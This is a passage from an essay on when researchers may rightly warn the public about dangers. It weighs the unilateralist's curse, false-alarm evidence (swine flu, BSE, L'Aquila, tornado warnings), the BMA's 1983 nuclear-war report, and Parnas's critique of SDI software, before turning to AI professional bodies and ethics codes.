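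Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations act alone less often. They might share their evidence, hold a vote, or leave the decision to an existing institution. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could settle its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February. Someone who can't consult the others can require stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a person who knows that three others face the same choice should act only if her estimate of the action's value exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of the error.

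Their paper also contains the best objection to the principle. They admit it isn't clear that following it would have made history go better, because much of what we now consider progress began with people whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so if he had imagined a vote among them and obeyed it, he would have kept quiet. They reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones, and that a vote including outsiders might have favoured Ellsberg.

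The forum essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case against the principle around this admission. I think neither side can win with famous examples, for the reason Bostrom and his co-authors give. Another essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that people wrongly think the curse affects any group of agents. Agents who allow for their own fallibility will already be more cautious, though few of us do this as carefully as a model requires.

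More importantly for the right to warn, most public warnings don't fit the model very well. The curse is worst when one person's act settles the matter. In one of the paper's cases, staff at the *Progressive*, a magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than good. Once it was published, nobody could take it back. But if one of our nine researchers tells a reporter that a test result alarms her, the other eight can tell the same reporter that it doesn't alarm them. The public then has both opinions, which is closer to a vote than to a unilateral act.

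The model also assumes that an action is equally valuable whoever takes it. This is untrue of warnings, because a warning that eight colleagues reject will persuade fewer people. So the curse is a strong reason for caution about disclosing dangerous details, or about warnings that could cause a panic before anyone can reply. But it is a weak reason to restrict expressions of concern, as long as people who disagree are free to say so and the person giving the warning doesn't hide the disagreement.

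### How often do people raise false alarms?

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often governments had acted on dangers that turned out not to exist. They wrote their review for the European Environment Agency, whose earlier volume on ignored warnings covered only missed alarms. The volume's editors had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

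They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from academia, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called false alarms. For each case they looked first for reviews by international scientific bodies, then for reviews by national agencies, and used journal articles only if they found neither. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that the risk didn't exist.

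| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation followed | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Remedy would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

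The other three genuine false alarms were the American swine flu programme of 1976, limits on food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in expectation of a crop disease that didn't return in force. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed ones and that the fear of them is misplaced.

The review supports the narrower conclusion that most of the cases critics cite as needless regulation are poor examples of it. It can't show that 4 in 88 warnings are false, because the 88 are disputed cases and nobody knows how many warnings there were. The definition also places the burden of proof on the critics. A third of the cases are undecided, and if half of those risks prove imaginary, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20. Sorting the cases also takes judgement, as the reviewers acknowledge. They list monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that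 many people consider harmless, as a real risk.

The figure of 4 false alarms counts regulations rather than warnings, which is the main difficulty in applying it to a right to warn. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and ten of the co-authors later withdrew their support for the finding. In the meantime, vaccination rates in Britain fell. The table lists this false alarm among the 11 alarms without regulation, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. The figure of 4 therefore leaves out the harm done by false warnings that didn't lead to regulation.

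The swine flu case shows that leading experts can raise a false alarm. In January 1976 a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu resembling the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists believed that new strains always caused major epidemics. President Gerald Ford consulted leading experts, who voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and he decided to immunise the whole country. The epidemic never came. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine.

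The alarm came from the government and nearly all its experts, while outsiders and a few dissenters doubted it. One member of the official vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until clearer signs of an epidemic appeared, but the committee never properly discussed his idea. British researchers had injected six volunteers with the virus, and at worst it caused minor symptoms in four of them. The unanimous vote was much less reassuring than it seemed, because the experts shared the same theories about flu and were liable to be wrong together. A right to contradict officials can therefore reduce the harm from false alarms as well as prevent missed ones.

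Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong given what scientists believed at the time. That seems fair for the decision to make the vaccine, since the possible damage was vast. But storing it first would have avoided much of the harm from a false alarm, though it would have delayed vaccination if the epidemic had come.

### BSE and the campaign of reassurance

The 88 alleged false alarms include bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. The reviewers classed it as undecided, which is surprising because it is Britain's best-known example of a government reassuring people too much.

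BSE is a fatal brain disease of cattle. For years British ministers and officials told the public that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught the disease. By October 2000, when an official inquiry published its findings, 77 people had died of the human form, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*.

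The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) cleared the government of lying. Ministers and officials believed that the risk to humans was remote, so they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry nevertheless judged that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake. The government had taken precautions in case BSE could kill people, but it hadn't told the public about that possibility, or even the people carrying out the precautions. Workers who remove the suspect parts of a carcass have more reason to be thorough if they know that lives may depend on it.

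Officials thought beef was safe as long as everyone observed the precautions, but some of their reassurances left out this condition. The BSE Inquiry found that these statements gave the impression that people couldn't catch BSE at all. The government didn't conceal what scientists were learning about the disease, but it never told the public that this had changed how likely it was that people could catch it. The inquiry thought the resulting impression contributed significantly to the public's sense of betrayal in 1996.

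We can't blame reassurance for all the deaths, since the disease takes years to appear and some victims presumably caught it before anyone suspected a danger to humans. But the case shows that honest officials can mislead people badly when they think their main task is to prevent panic. In terms of the rule, the officials had a low p and a vivid idea of C, which included the loss of beef exports. They seem to have given little thought to how being wrong would affect their own credibility.

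### L'Aquila: an unsound warning and a false reassurance

The people who worried about BSE turned out to be right. The earthquake at L'Aquila in central Italy is a harder case, because the man who warned the public had no good evidence.

*Public understanding and scientific uncertainty* (Demichelis and Ongaro, 2024) describes a series of small tremors that began in October 2008 and went on for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who lived in the city, hoped to predict earthquakes by measuring radon, a radioactive gas whose levels fluctuate with seismic activity. He took the measurements as a hobby. On 29 March 2009 he told the authorities to expect a strong earthquake within a week, probably centred on Sulmona, about 40 kilometres away.

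*Prophet without honour* (Eldred, 2009) cites press reports that vans with loudspeakers drove around spreading the warning. The local authorities reported Giuliani to the police for scaremongering, and he had to take his predictions off the internet. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, announced that Giuliani would face prosecution. Wiretaps published in l'Unità's *Per ripicca Bertolaso decise di sottovalutare il terremoto* (2010) record Bertolaso saying in mid-March that he would report such a man for raising a false alarm and see him "massacred". The newspaper claimed that Bertolaso then called a meeting of the government's expert committee on major risks to discredit Giuliani. Demichelis and Ongaro say more mildly that he intended to reassure the population.

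The committee met in L'Aquila on 31 March for about an hour. Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, then said on television that there was no reason to treat a series of small shocks as the precursor of a large one, and told viewers to go home and have a glass of wine. At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city and killed 308 people. After two noticeable tremors a few hours earlier, some residents had gone out to sleep in their cars, but many others had stayed indoors because officials had told them that everything was normal. Nature (2011) quoted a man who called the assurances "anaesthetizing".

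Survivors filed a criminal complaint, and in October 2012 a court sentenced all seven defendants, De Bernardinis and six scientists, to six years in prison. They were charged with assessing the risk badly and giving the public "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory" information about it, but many scientists abroad protested that the court had punished their colleagues for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. Thomas Jordan, who chaired an international review of Italian earthquake forecasting, had already told Physics World that the researchers were in no position to advise evacuation. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced the sentence of De Bernardinis, the official who had gone on television, to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions.

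Officials were right to contradict Giuliani, because his method does not work. Radon levels change so often that a system based on them would give far too many false alarms, and measuring gas in the air doesn't show where an earthquake will start. His timing was good, but anyone who acted on his prediction would have evacuated the wrong town. Lucibella, reporting on the convictions for the American Physical Society, wrote that geologists and seismologists see no scientific basis for his method.

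They wrongly inferred that, because his prediction was worthless, there was nothing to worry about. A series of tremors can raise the chance of a large earthquake as much as a thousandfold and still leave it very low. An official could honestly have said this and added that people in weak old houses might sensibly sleep elsewhere after a strong tremor. Some invented figures show why such advice can be reasonable when an evacuation isn't. Suppose the tremors had raised the chance of a disaster to 0.5%, and that a disaster would do 1,000 units of damage. Evacuating the city might prevent 80% of the damage, an expected saving of 4 units, but could easily cost 50. Advice to people in weak houses might prevent only 20%, an expected saving of 1 unit, but cost perhaps 0.5.

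Many residents had already been sleeping outside during the tremors, so the reassurance was worse than silence for anyone it persuaded to go back inside. It also had nothing to do with whether Giuliani was free to speak. Prosecuting him could not make the buildings safer, and it shifted the debate from the danger to his radon detectors. The government should have answered his bad warning with a better account of the risk, which its own scientists could have given.

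### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

If people learn from false alarms to ignore warnings, then each false alarm reduces e for everyone who warns later, including those who are right. The evidence comes mostly from natural hazards and is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in parts of the United States with different records of false warnings. After allowing for other differences, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths.

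Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found little sign of the effect on the Carolina coast, which two hurricanes threatened within a couple of months in 1996. An evacuation order that turned out to be unnecessary for one hurricane had little influence on whether residents left for the next. The two results may be compatible. Tornado warnings are frequent, brief and mostly false, so people can learn to ignore them. A hurricane is visible on television for days, and when it turns aside at the last moment, residents can see that the order was reasonable.

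This suggests that a false alarm does less harm when the warner has explained her reasons and said how uncertain she is. If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, a researcher who called it certain has been proved wrong, but one who gave it a 5% chance has not. Warnings about AI are harder to score than either kind of weather warning, because most name no date, or one several years away. Neither the people who give them nor the critics who call them exaggerated can yet point to a record of successes or failures.

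False alarms weaken later warnings, which is the best argument for some kind of filter on who may speak. But a filter depends on the judgment of whoever operates it, and governments gave the false reassurances about beef and earthquakes and raised the false alarm about swine flu. It would have helped in all three cases if more people had been able to contradict the official view early, and give their reasons, without suffering for it. Wakefield's warning did real damage despite such freedom, but other researchers who were free to publish their findings showed that he was wrong.

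## When doctors and computer scientists contradicted governments

A professional body that contradicts a government speaks for a whole occupation, but its members often disagree, and many may work for the government. Two professions ran into these difficulties in the 1980s, when British doctors asked what hospitals could do after a nuclear attack and American computer scientists asked whether software could stop one.

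### The British Medical Association's inquiry

In the early 1980s British officials were planning how the National Health Service would treat the casualties of a nuclear attack. The Home Office told the police in confidential guidance that casualties could overwhelm the surviving hospitals in some areas, according to Taras Young, who quotes the guidance in a piece for the Wellcome Collection, a museum and library in London. Officials were more hopeful in public. In 1982 Michael Prophet of the health department told an audience at the Royal College of Physicians that planners could not assume the very worst case, and that doctors would be just the people to help clear up the mess, given their knowledge of preventive medicine.

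Health workers who thought this absurd had founded the Medical Campaign Against Nuclear Weapons in 1980, and it soon had thousands of members. The British Medical Association (BMA) is the doctors' professional body and trade union. In 1981, delegates at its annual policy-making meeting passed a resolution urging its Board of Science and Education to investigate the medical impact of nuclear weapons and the value of civil defence. The archive note to Wellcome Collection's *Papers concerning BMA Board of Science and Education Reports on medical impact* records that Sir John Stallworthy, who chaired the board, led the inquiry, and that the BMA invited evidence from any person or organisation.

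S. Watkins, a delegate in 1983, later described the affair in his book *Medicine and Labour*, part of which the Socialist Health Association has put online. He says that the board was reluctant to take the job, and that the members of the inquiry had little sympathy with the disarmament campaigners until the evidence persuaded them. Watkins was on the campaigners' side, so he had a reason to favour this account, but the board had certainly not volunteered.

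After 18 months' work, the inquiry published *The Medical Effects of Nuclear War* in March 1983. The inquiry's members had to choose between two sets of projections for blast, heat and radiation, one from the Home Office and the other from a campaigning group, Scientists Against Nuclear Arms. They examined the group's methods and judged its projections more realistic. This exposed them to the charge of taking sides, although the group had taken most of its methods and figures from the US Department of Defense and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

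| | Home Office | BMA |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from burns | Left out | 2 to 3 million |
| Deaths from fallout | Under 1 million | Towards the higher end of other estimates, which reached 11 million |
| Explosive power of the attack | Its own planning assumption | Possibly three to four times as much |

Some of this gap came from different judgements about an uncertain future, but the difference over burns arose because the Home Office had left them out, even though other government departments were warning of vast numbers of burn casualties.

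The inquiry's main finding was that even a bomb of the size used at Hiroshima, dropped on one major city, would completely overwhelm the country's remaining medical services. The London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal's *Nuclear War and the Provision of Health Services* reproduces the passage. According to *Doctors and the bomb* (1983), an editorial in the BMA's journal, a one-megaton bomb over London in the daytime would leave 650,000 people with major burns. The hospitals of England and Wales had 136,000 beds for acute cases, so there would be nearly five burns patients for every bed, even if all the beds were empty and undamaged and nobody needed one for other injuries or radiation sickness. Most experts expected an attack of about 200 megatons.

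The country also could not make up the shortfall in the last weeks before a war. It would have to stay on a more or less permanent emergency footing to have enough blood products and doctors with the right training. The inquiry agreed with the government that mass evacuation was pointless, because hardly any part of Britain was far from a likely target. It had little confidence in the household shelters the government recommended, because people would still lack clean water and food when they came out.

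### Did the doctors stray into politics?

The first official answer came within days and appears in Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament. The MP Renée Short asked what studies the health department was making in the light of the report. Kenneth Clarke, a health minister, replied that the department had read it and noted its contents, but that the report's conclusions were "largely based on an opinion of political and defence issues", in particular the likely scale of an attack.

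On 8 April the Home Office wrote to its regional scientific advisers, volunteers who would have assessed the damage in a war. According to Young, it wrote that the report was "strongly influenced by CND-type propaganda" (CND is the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament) and could not be regarded as an objective scientific document. When an MP asked why the department had sent the letter, the Home Office minister Douglas Hurd described it much more mildly, saying, according to Hansard, that it was intended to tell the advisers what the Home Office and its scientists thought of the report and how much weight to give its criticisms.

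The *Daily Mail* accused the BMA of "quack Kremlinology". The nurses' union, the Royal College of Nursing, supported the BMA with its own report, which called the government's plans "totally inadequate". In July the journalist Duncan Campbell went through the official criticisms for the *New Statesman*. *Life After the Bomb* (Campbell, 1983) pointed out that they often contradicted the government's own earlier reports on surviving a nuclear war.

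Clarke's objection has some merit. Doctors have no special expertise in predicting how many warheads the Soviet Union would fire at Britain, or whether a limited nuclear war would stay limited. All but one of the experts who advised the inquiry thought it would escalate to an all-out exchange. Doctors can pass on that opinion but can't add authority to it, and a minister who sees intelligence reports could fairly claim to know more.

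But the finding about hospitals hardly depends on the scale of the attack. Even if the BMA's experts had overestimated it fourfold, and 50 megatons fell on Britain instead of 200, that would still be fifty times the explosive power of the bomb that left five burns patients for every bed. The London tribunal, an unofficial hearing on nuclear weapons at which a BMA under-secretary gave evidence, also thought that the report's essential conclusions stood whoever was right about the Home Office's calculations. Clarke did not try to show that the NHS could cope with one bomb, which he needed to do to rebut the report.

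*World Medicine*, a magazine for doctors, raised a subtler objection. It admired the report as "meticulously non-political", but pointed out that the BMA had in effect taken a political position by publishing it. The report did have political effects. A general election was approaching, nuclear disarmament was one of the main issues, and the Labour Party was delighted with the report. But if political effects were enough to disqualify a finding, no professional body could publish anything that embarrassed one party more than another. It seems fairer to ask whether a competent doctor with the opposite politics would have reached the same findings, as she would have on hospital beds and burns.

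The editorial in the BMA's journal came closer to the limits of medical expertise when it concluded that the rational medical response was to concentrate on prevention. Supporters of nuclear deterrence and supporters of disarmament could both agree with that conclusion, because their disagreement is about what prevents a war, which medicine can't settle.

### The vote at Dundee

When the BMA's delegates met in Dundee that summer, they had to decide whether the association should take a political stance on disarmament. Watkins counted 17 motions on disarmament. Ten called for disarmament by all sides, one for Britain to disarm alone and six for a freeze. Five more called for the BMA to take no political stance, a position that the conferences of family doctors and of hospital consultants had already adopted. After a long debate, and on the advice of the chairman of the BMA's council, the delegates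 voted 248 to 70 to take no political stance. They also endorsed the report by a large majority, told the BMA to publicise it widely, and called on medical schools to teach the effects of nuclear war.

Campaigners saw the vote as a defeat, but Watkins came to think it had helped them, because the report now came from an organisation that had refused to join either side. As evidence, he points to the Medical Practitioners' Union, a left-wing body that had published very similar conclusions two years earlier with much less influence. The BMA was also larger and its analysis more detailed, so politics can't fully explain the difference, though it probably mattered.

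The delegates did not strictly follow their resolution. Josephs (1989) notes in *1983 to 1988* that the next annual meeting called for a massive transfer of money from military to health budgets around the world. According to Watkins, it passed with little controversy because nobody objects to worldwide disarmament.

### What the government changed

In the summer of 1983 the BMA also decided to cooperate with the government on civil defence, and ministers used this decision to deflect questions about its report. When another MP, Roger Thomas, asked whether the BMA wanted the government to carry out the report's proposals, Hurd replied, according to Hansard, that he had received no communication about it and hoped to discuss the BMA's cooperation shortly.

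John Patten, a health minister, met the BMA in October and invited it to help revise the department's instructions to the NHS on planning for war. In June 1984 he said that a draft was progressing well and that the BMA would see it as soon as possible (Hansard, 1984). But when asked about the report itself, he only referred to Clarke's original reply.

The revised instructions followed in 1985. Watkins says they dealt almost entirely with conventional war and mentioned nuclear war only in brackets, footnotes and passing references. This spared the government an argument it was losing. Doctors who thought planning for nuclear war was a sham could leave it out, and ministers could point to the footnotes and deny that they had backed down. Watkins calls the result a draw. Josephs, a community physician (a doctor who plans health services), calls the consultation with the government "fruitless".

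In February 1986 the MP Gavin Strang asked what discussions ministers had recently held with the BMA about estimating casualties. Giles Shaw of the Home Office replied, "None, Sir," and added that the government did not make detailed estimates, because they would depend on the enemy's intentions (Hansard, 1986). Three years earlier the Home Office did have figures, which the BMA criticised. Giving up an estimate one can't defend is an improvement, but it left the public with no official figure.

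Many of these doctors worked for the service whose plans they criticised. Stuart Horner, a member of the inquiry, publicly denounced the NHS's civil defence planning while he was district medical officer for Croydon, one of the people meant to carry it out. The publicity led ministers to meet the BMA committee he chaired. The committee agreed to tell the press nothing, because the BMA's leaders wanted to calm things down during the election campaign, but somebody leaked a full account of the meeting. At the Faculty of Community Medicine, a separate professional body, some regional medical officers threatened to resign over the first draft of a statement on civil defence. The version they could accept said that doctors should plan for every emergency but should not mislead the public about how well the plans would work.

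Some younger community physicians proposed to obey the instructions by writing honest plans, which would cover rationing food to people who could work and storing people dying of radiation sickness. Rod Griffiths, the district medical officer for central Birmingham, said his would include a map of medieval villages, so people would know where to find soil and water for a few hundred survivors. Watkins doubted that more than a handful of districts would have done this, but honest plans would have embarrassed the government more than a refusal to plan.

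### The computing profession's general warning

On 8 October 1984 the governing council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest American society of computer scientists, passed a resolution on a broader and safer subject, the fallibility of computer systems. In February 1985 the ACM's president, Adele Goldberg, published a letter expressing concern about humanity's "increasingly critical dependence on the use of computers" (quoted in MetaFilter's *Complex Systems Break in Complex Ways*, 2015).

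In *The Boundaries of Responsibility*, the historian Devin Kennedy (2025) describes the 1984 statement as an attempt at "shoring up confidence in the reliability of computer systems", though it sounds like a warning. Kennedy writes that the statement was the profession's response to studies by the Office of Technology Assessment and the OECD, a club of rich countries, which had alarmed people in 1981 about how vulnerable society was to computer breakdowns. Since the Vietnam War, some members had wanted the ACM to oppose military uses of computing, and the statement rejected this.

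The two descriptions are compatible. A profession that wants to persuade people it takes failure seriously can admit that its products fail, and it may well earn more trust by admitting this than by denying it. But a resolution about computers in general does not contradict any particular government, whereas the BMA had told ministers that a specific plan would not work.

The more lasting result was the RISKS Forum, an email digest that Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI edited for the ACM's committee on public policy. The first issue, on 1 August 1985, began with the council's resolution (Neumann, 1986, in *RISKS-1.46*). By the end of January 1986 he had sent out 45 issues, in which readers reported failures and argued about their causes. The second issue included an item about a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant that injured 135 people (Neumann, 1985, in *RISKS-1.2*). Nobody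 had yet programmed the plant's computer to recognise the chemical that escaped, and an operator misread the computer's results and mistook the chemical for another.

The BMA had taken 18 months to produce a single agreed position. The forum could publish within days, but its contributors each gave their own view. Neumann told readers who thought a discussion was one-sided that it was up to them to supply the other side. This was a good way to spread evidence quickly and let other people correct it, but nobody could quote the result to a minister as the profession's opinion.

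### David Parnas resigns

Much of the forum's early argument was about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan had asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The plan required computers to direct orbiting sensors and weapons against thousands of warheads and decoys at once. David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, recalls in *SDI* (Parnas, 1988) that the Pentagon's SDI office invited him in May 1985 to join a panel on the computing problem, at $1,000 a day. On 28 June he resigned and sent the office eight short essays explaining why the software could never be trustworthy.

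He published the essays, though he could have left them as advice to officials. He wrote in his resignation letter that scientists had "no technological magic" that would do what Reagan wanted, and that the president and the public should know it (quoted in Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* called this the first known resignation by a scientist the SDI office had hired.

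Parnas (1985) begins *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* by explaining why engineers can trust what they build. Most traditional products behave continuously. A slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly more, so an engineer who knows how the beam behaves under a few loads can calculate what happens in between. A machine made of switches doesn't behave continuously, but if it has only a few switches, she can test every setting. A computer chip has an enormous number of switches, but it consists mostly of copies of a few small circuits, each of which she can test completely.

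Software has neither continuity nor much repetition. One wrong character can change everything a program does, and there are too many cases to test them all. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings. A hundred have about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take around 40 trillion years to test at a billion settings a second. Dividing a program into small parts helps, but the parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee. Mathematical proof might one day replace testing, but in 1985 the formulas that described a program were often harder to understand than the program.

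Programmers make software reliable by using it, finding what goes wrong and fixing it. Parnas, who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, noted that the US Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and that soldiers in Vietnam had left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A missile defence could not be made reliable this way, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack beforehand and a real one might be over in half an hour. The system would also be the largest software project anyone had attempted, and its designers would have to guess what the enemy's decoys would look like and which of their own satellites would survive the first minutes.

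He considered the remedies supporters hoped for, including artificial intelligence. Major Simon Worden of the SDI office had said in *Technology Review* that AI would have to write and debug the software. But code written by AI would still have needed a realistic test.

### The argument over authority

John McCarthy of Stanford University, one of the founders of AI research, made the most direct attack on critics like Parnas. In messages to colleagues in August, which Neumann reprinted, he accused them of "claiming an authority they do not possess". He argued that no accepted principle of computer science showed that people could not write and debug a particular program that was mathematically possible. He suspected they opposed the project for other reasons and were exaggerating their authority to help their cause.

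Parnas replied that McCarthy hadn't read what he was criticising. He said he had argued only that nobody could know such a program worked, not that nobody could write one. His essays rest on this narrower claim, which is much easier to defend. But he had written in their introduction that many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built", and he had told the *Los Angeles Times* that he didn't think anybody would build one. McCarthy's misreading was therefore partly Parnas's fault, and people who give warnings should avoid overstating their claims in interviews.

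McCarthy was right that no theorem settled the matter. Peter Karp, another contributor, answered that the practical question was how likely a sufficiently reliable program was, and that people who had built large systems were among the best placed to judge. Their judgment has the same kind of authority as a doctor's prognosis. According to *Speaking as scientists*, a history of the debate, the physicists treated Star Wars as a set of simple systems under fundamental physical laws, while the computer professionals spoke of complex systems and the way people produce them. Experience of that kind is evidence, but it is easier for another expert to dispute than an argument from physical law.

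The suspicion about motives does not fit Parnas well. He had worked on defence projects for years, including the combat software of a Navy bomber, said he had no general objection to weapons, and was giving up $1,000 a day.

Some people disagreed with Parnas without defending the programme. One was Martin Moore, a software analyst in Florida who had written most of the code for the system that destroys rockets when they veer off course after launch from Cape Canaveral. The system had to work, and nobody could test it fully without destroying a rocket, yet he thought its risk of failure was acceptably low. His example is evidence against any claim that untested software is worthless, but it is weaker evidence against Parnas's argument, because a stray rocket doesn't release decoys or fire on the system meant to destroy it.

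### How officials answered

Commander James Offutt of the SDI office conceded more than the headlines suggested. He told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable. He said the research was meant to find better ones, and that computer simulation could replace a real test.

Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the panel in August, reported that its members accepted Parnas's view that neither present techniques nor AI nor mathematical proof would produce software for the design then under consideration. But they hoped to change the problem into one they could solve. Their minutes described the critics as an unpaid "red team", people who look for weaknesses so that the designers can fix them. One member, Richard Lipton, was more irritated and wanted to know how anyone could call their proposal impossible when they did not yet know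 what they would propose.

The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), dated December 1985 but still unreleased in mid-January, concluded that suitable software could be built with technology that engineers could develop in the next several years, provided that they designed the whole system around the software. Contractors had been choosing the weapons and sensors first and treating the software as an extra. The panel wanted groups of satellites that could fight largely on their own, because it had found that close coordination, for example to stop two weapons from firing at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 per cent and made the system much harder to test.

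Independence would help with testing. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about 80 per cent of a large number to do so, as long as one missile's failure doesn't cause another's. They can't reason like this about parts that must all cooperate, because some faults appear only when everything runs together under heavy load. But satellites running the same program may all contain the same mistake, and then they fail together however little they communicate.

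The panel agreed with Parnas that a full-scale test was impossible short of a war. But it asked less of the software than Reagan had. It expected early versions to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, not to be nearly perfect. The panel therefore rejected Parnas's conclusion about the programme while accepting much of his case against the original goal.

In December a Senate subcommittee heard both sides. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories argued that the telephone network was more reliable than its parts, and that a missile defence could likewise survive small failures (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). Parnas answered that people had used the telephone system heavily for years and that no enemy was trying to make it fail. He added that his criticisms also applied to decentralised designs. Buchsbaum and Danny Cohen, the other witness who opposed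 Parnas, both sat on panels that the Pentagon had organised. Cohen was on the one that Parnas had left.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

The ACM was unwilling to take a position on military projects, but a smaller group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), did so. It began in 1981 among computer scientists who feared a nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes how its early members analysed military planning documents and criticised the use of computers in battle on technical grounds. Its chapter in Madison, Wisconsin, wrote a paper for lay readers on computer unreliability and nuclear war, originally for a symposium on the medical consequences of such a war. CPSR's newsletter carried Jon Jacky's report on a 1985 debate about SDI's software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Against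 artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky recalls that he had already made the case against the software in *The Atlantic* that June, in what he believes was the first popular article on the subject.

CPSR also advised on and endorsed a lawsuit that Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, brought against the US defence secretary in February 1984 over the ability to launch nuclear missiles on a warning of attack. He argued that this capability unconstitutionally gave a computer Congress's power to declare war. Computer scientists could speak with authority about how often warning systems give false alarms, but not about the meaning of the Constitution. The complaint about straying into politics is therefore stronger here than it was against the BMA, though everyone is free to go to court.

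### What gave these warnings weight

The BMA ran its own inquiry, in which it invited evidence from anyone, compared the Home Office's figures with those of the Home Office's critics, and explained why it preferred one set. Parnas did something similar alone in a few weeks. The ACM's council passed a resolution without producing a comparable study of any particular system, and it seems no official needed to answer it. The BMA and Parnas both gave officials something specific to rebut, and in both cases the officials eventually adjusted their plans.

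The doctors and computer scientists were most open to criticism when they went beyond their expertise. Clarke criticized the BMA's assumptions about Soviet targeting, and McCarthy disputed the claim that the task was impossible. The same limit applies to professional bodies that now make statements about AI. Their members may know a great deal about how a system fails but little about what a rival country will do.

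A mandate from the members also matters because most people can't check a casualty estimate themselves, and will reasonably ask whether other experts accept it. A vote by delegates helps answer that question, though it doesn't make the estimate true. When McCarthy disputed the critics' claims about software, newspaper readers had no way to tell whether most computer scientists agreed with him or with the critics. CPSR couldn't tell them, because it drew its members from people who already shared its worries. The BMA could point to the delegates who had ordered the inquiry and then endorsed its report, including many who wanted nothing to do with disarmament.

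Members who can vote for their professional body to speak out can also vote for silence, or their leaders can prefer it, as the BMA's did during the election. Horner kept raising the issue in his own name. Parnas needed nobody's vote to publish his essays, and he had a professorship to go back to. A programmer whose only income came from an SDI contractor would have risked losing that income by publishing the same essays.

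## Professional bodies and AI today

When the BMA contradicted ministers about nuclear war in 1983, it spoke for doctors, who need a licence to practise. The societies that AI developers might join have codes of ethics and many members, but they don't control who may build an AI system.

### What AI development lacks

In most countries only people on an official register may practise medicine. To stay on it they must follow a code of conduct, and a tribunal can suspend them or strike them off. The body that speaks for a profession often doesn't hold these powers. In Britain the General Medical Council can strike a doctor off, but the BMA can't. In the United States, state boards license engineers, while the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is a voluntary society.

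A profession's monopoly on certain work matters most when a member sees a danger. Under the NSPE code, engineers may not sign plans that fall short of the applicable standards, and if the client insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw. Where the law requires a licensed engineer's seal on the drawings, an engineer's refusal stops construction until the owner finds someone else willing to sign. An AI researcher who refuses to approve a model cannot block its release in this way, because no law requires her signature.

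A licence also gives the public some reason to believe its holder, who has passed an examination and could lose her livelihood for serious misconduct. This is a better reason to trust an engineer about whether a beam will hold than about the future of AI, because tribunals punish bad practice but rarely consider bad forecasts.

Anyone with enough money and computing power can train an AI model, and no tribunal can forbid a developer to train another. Professional societies' codes bind only people who choose to join. Under the policies of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2017), the worst penalty for breaking its code is expulsion, and an expelled researcher could continue working on the same model.

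### What the codes require

The codes of the ACM, the IEEE and the NSPE all cover danger to the public, but they differ on whom to tell about it.

| | ACM | IEEE | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duty arises | On "any signs of system risks that might result in harm" | On "factors that might endanger the public or the environment" | When someone overrules the engineer and this endangers life or property |
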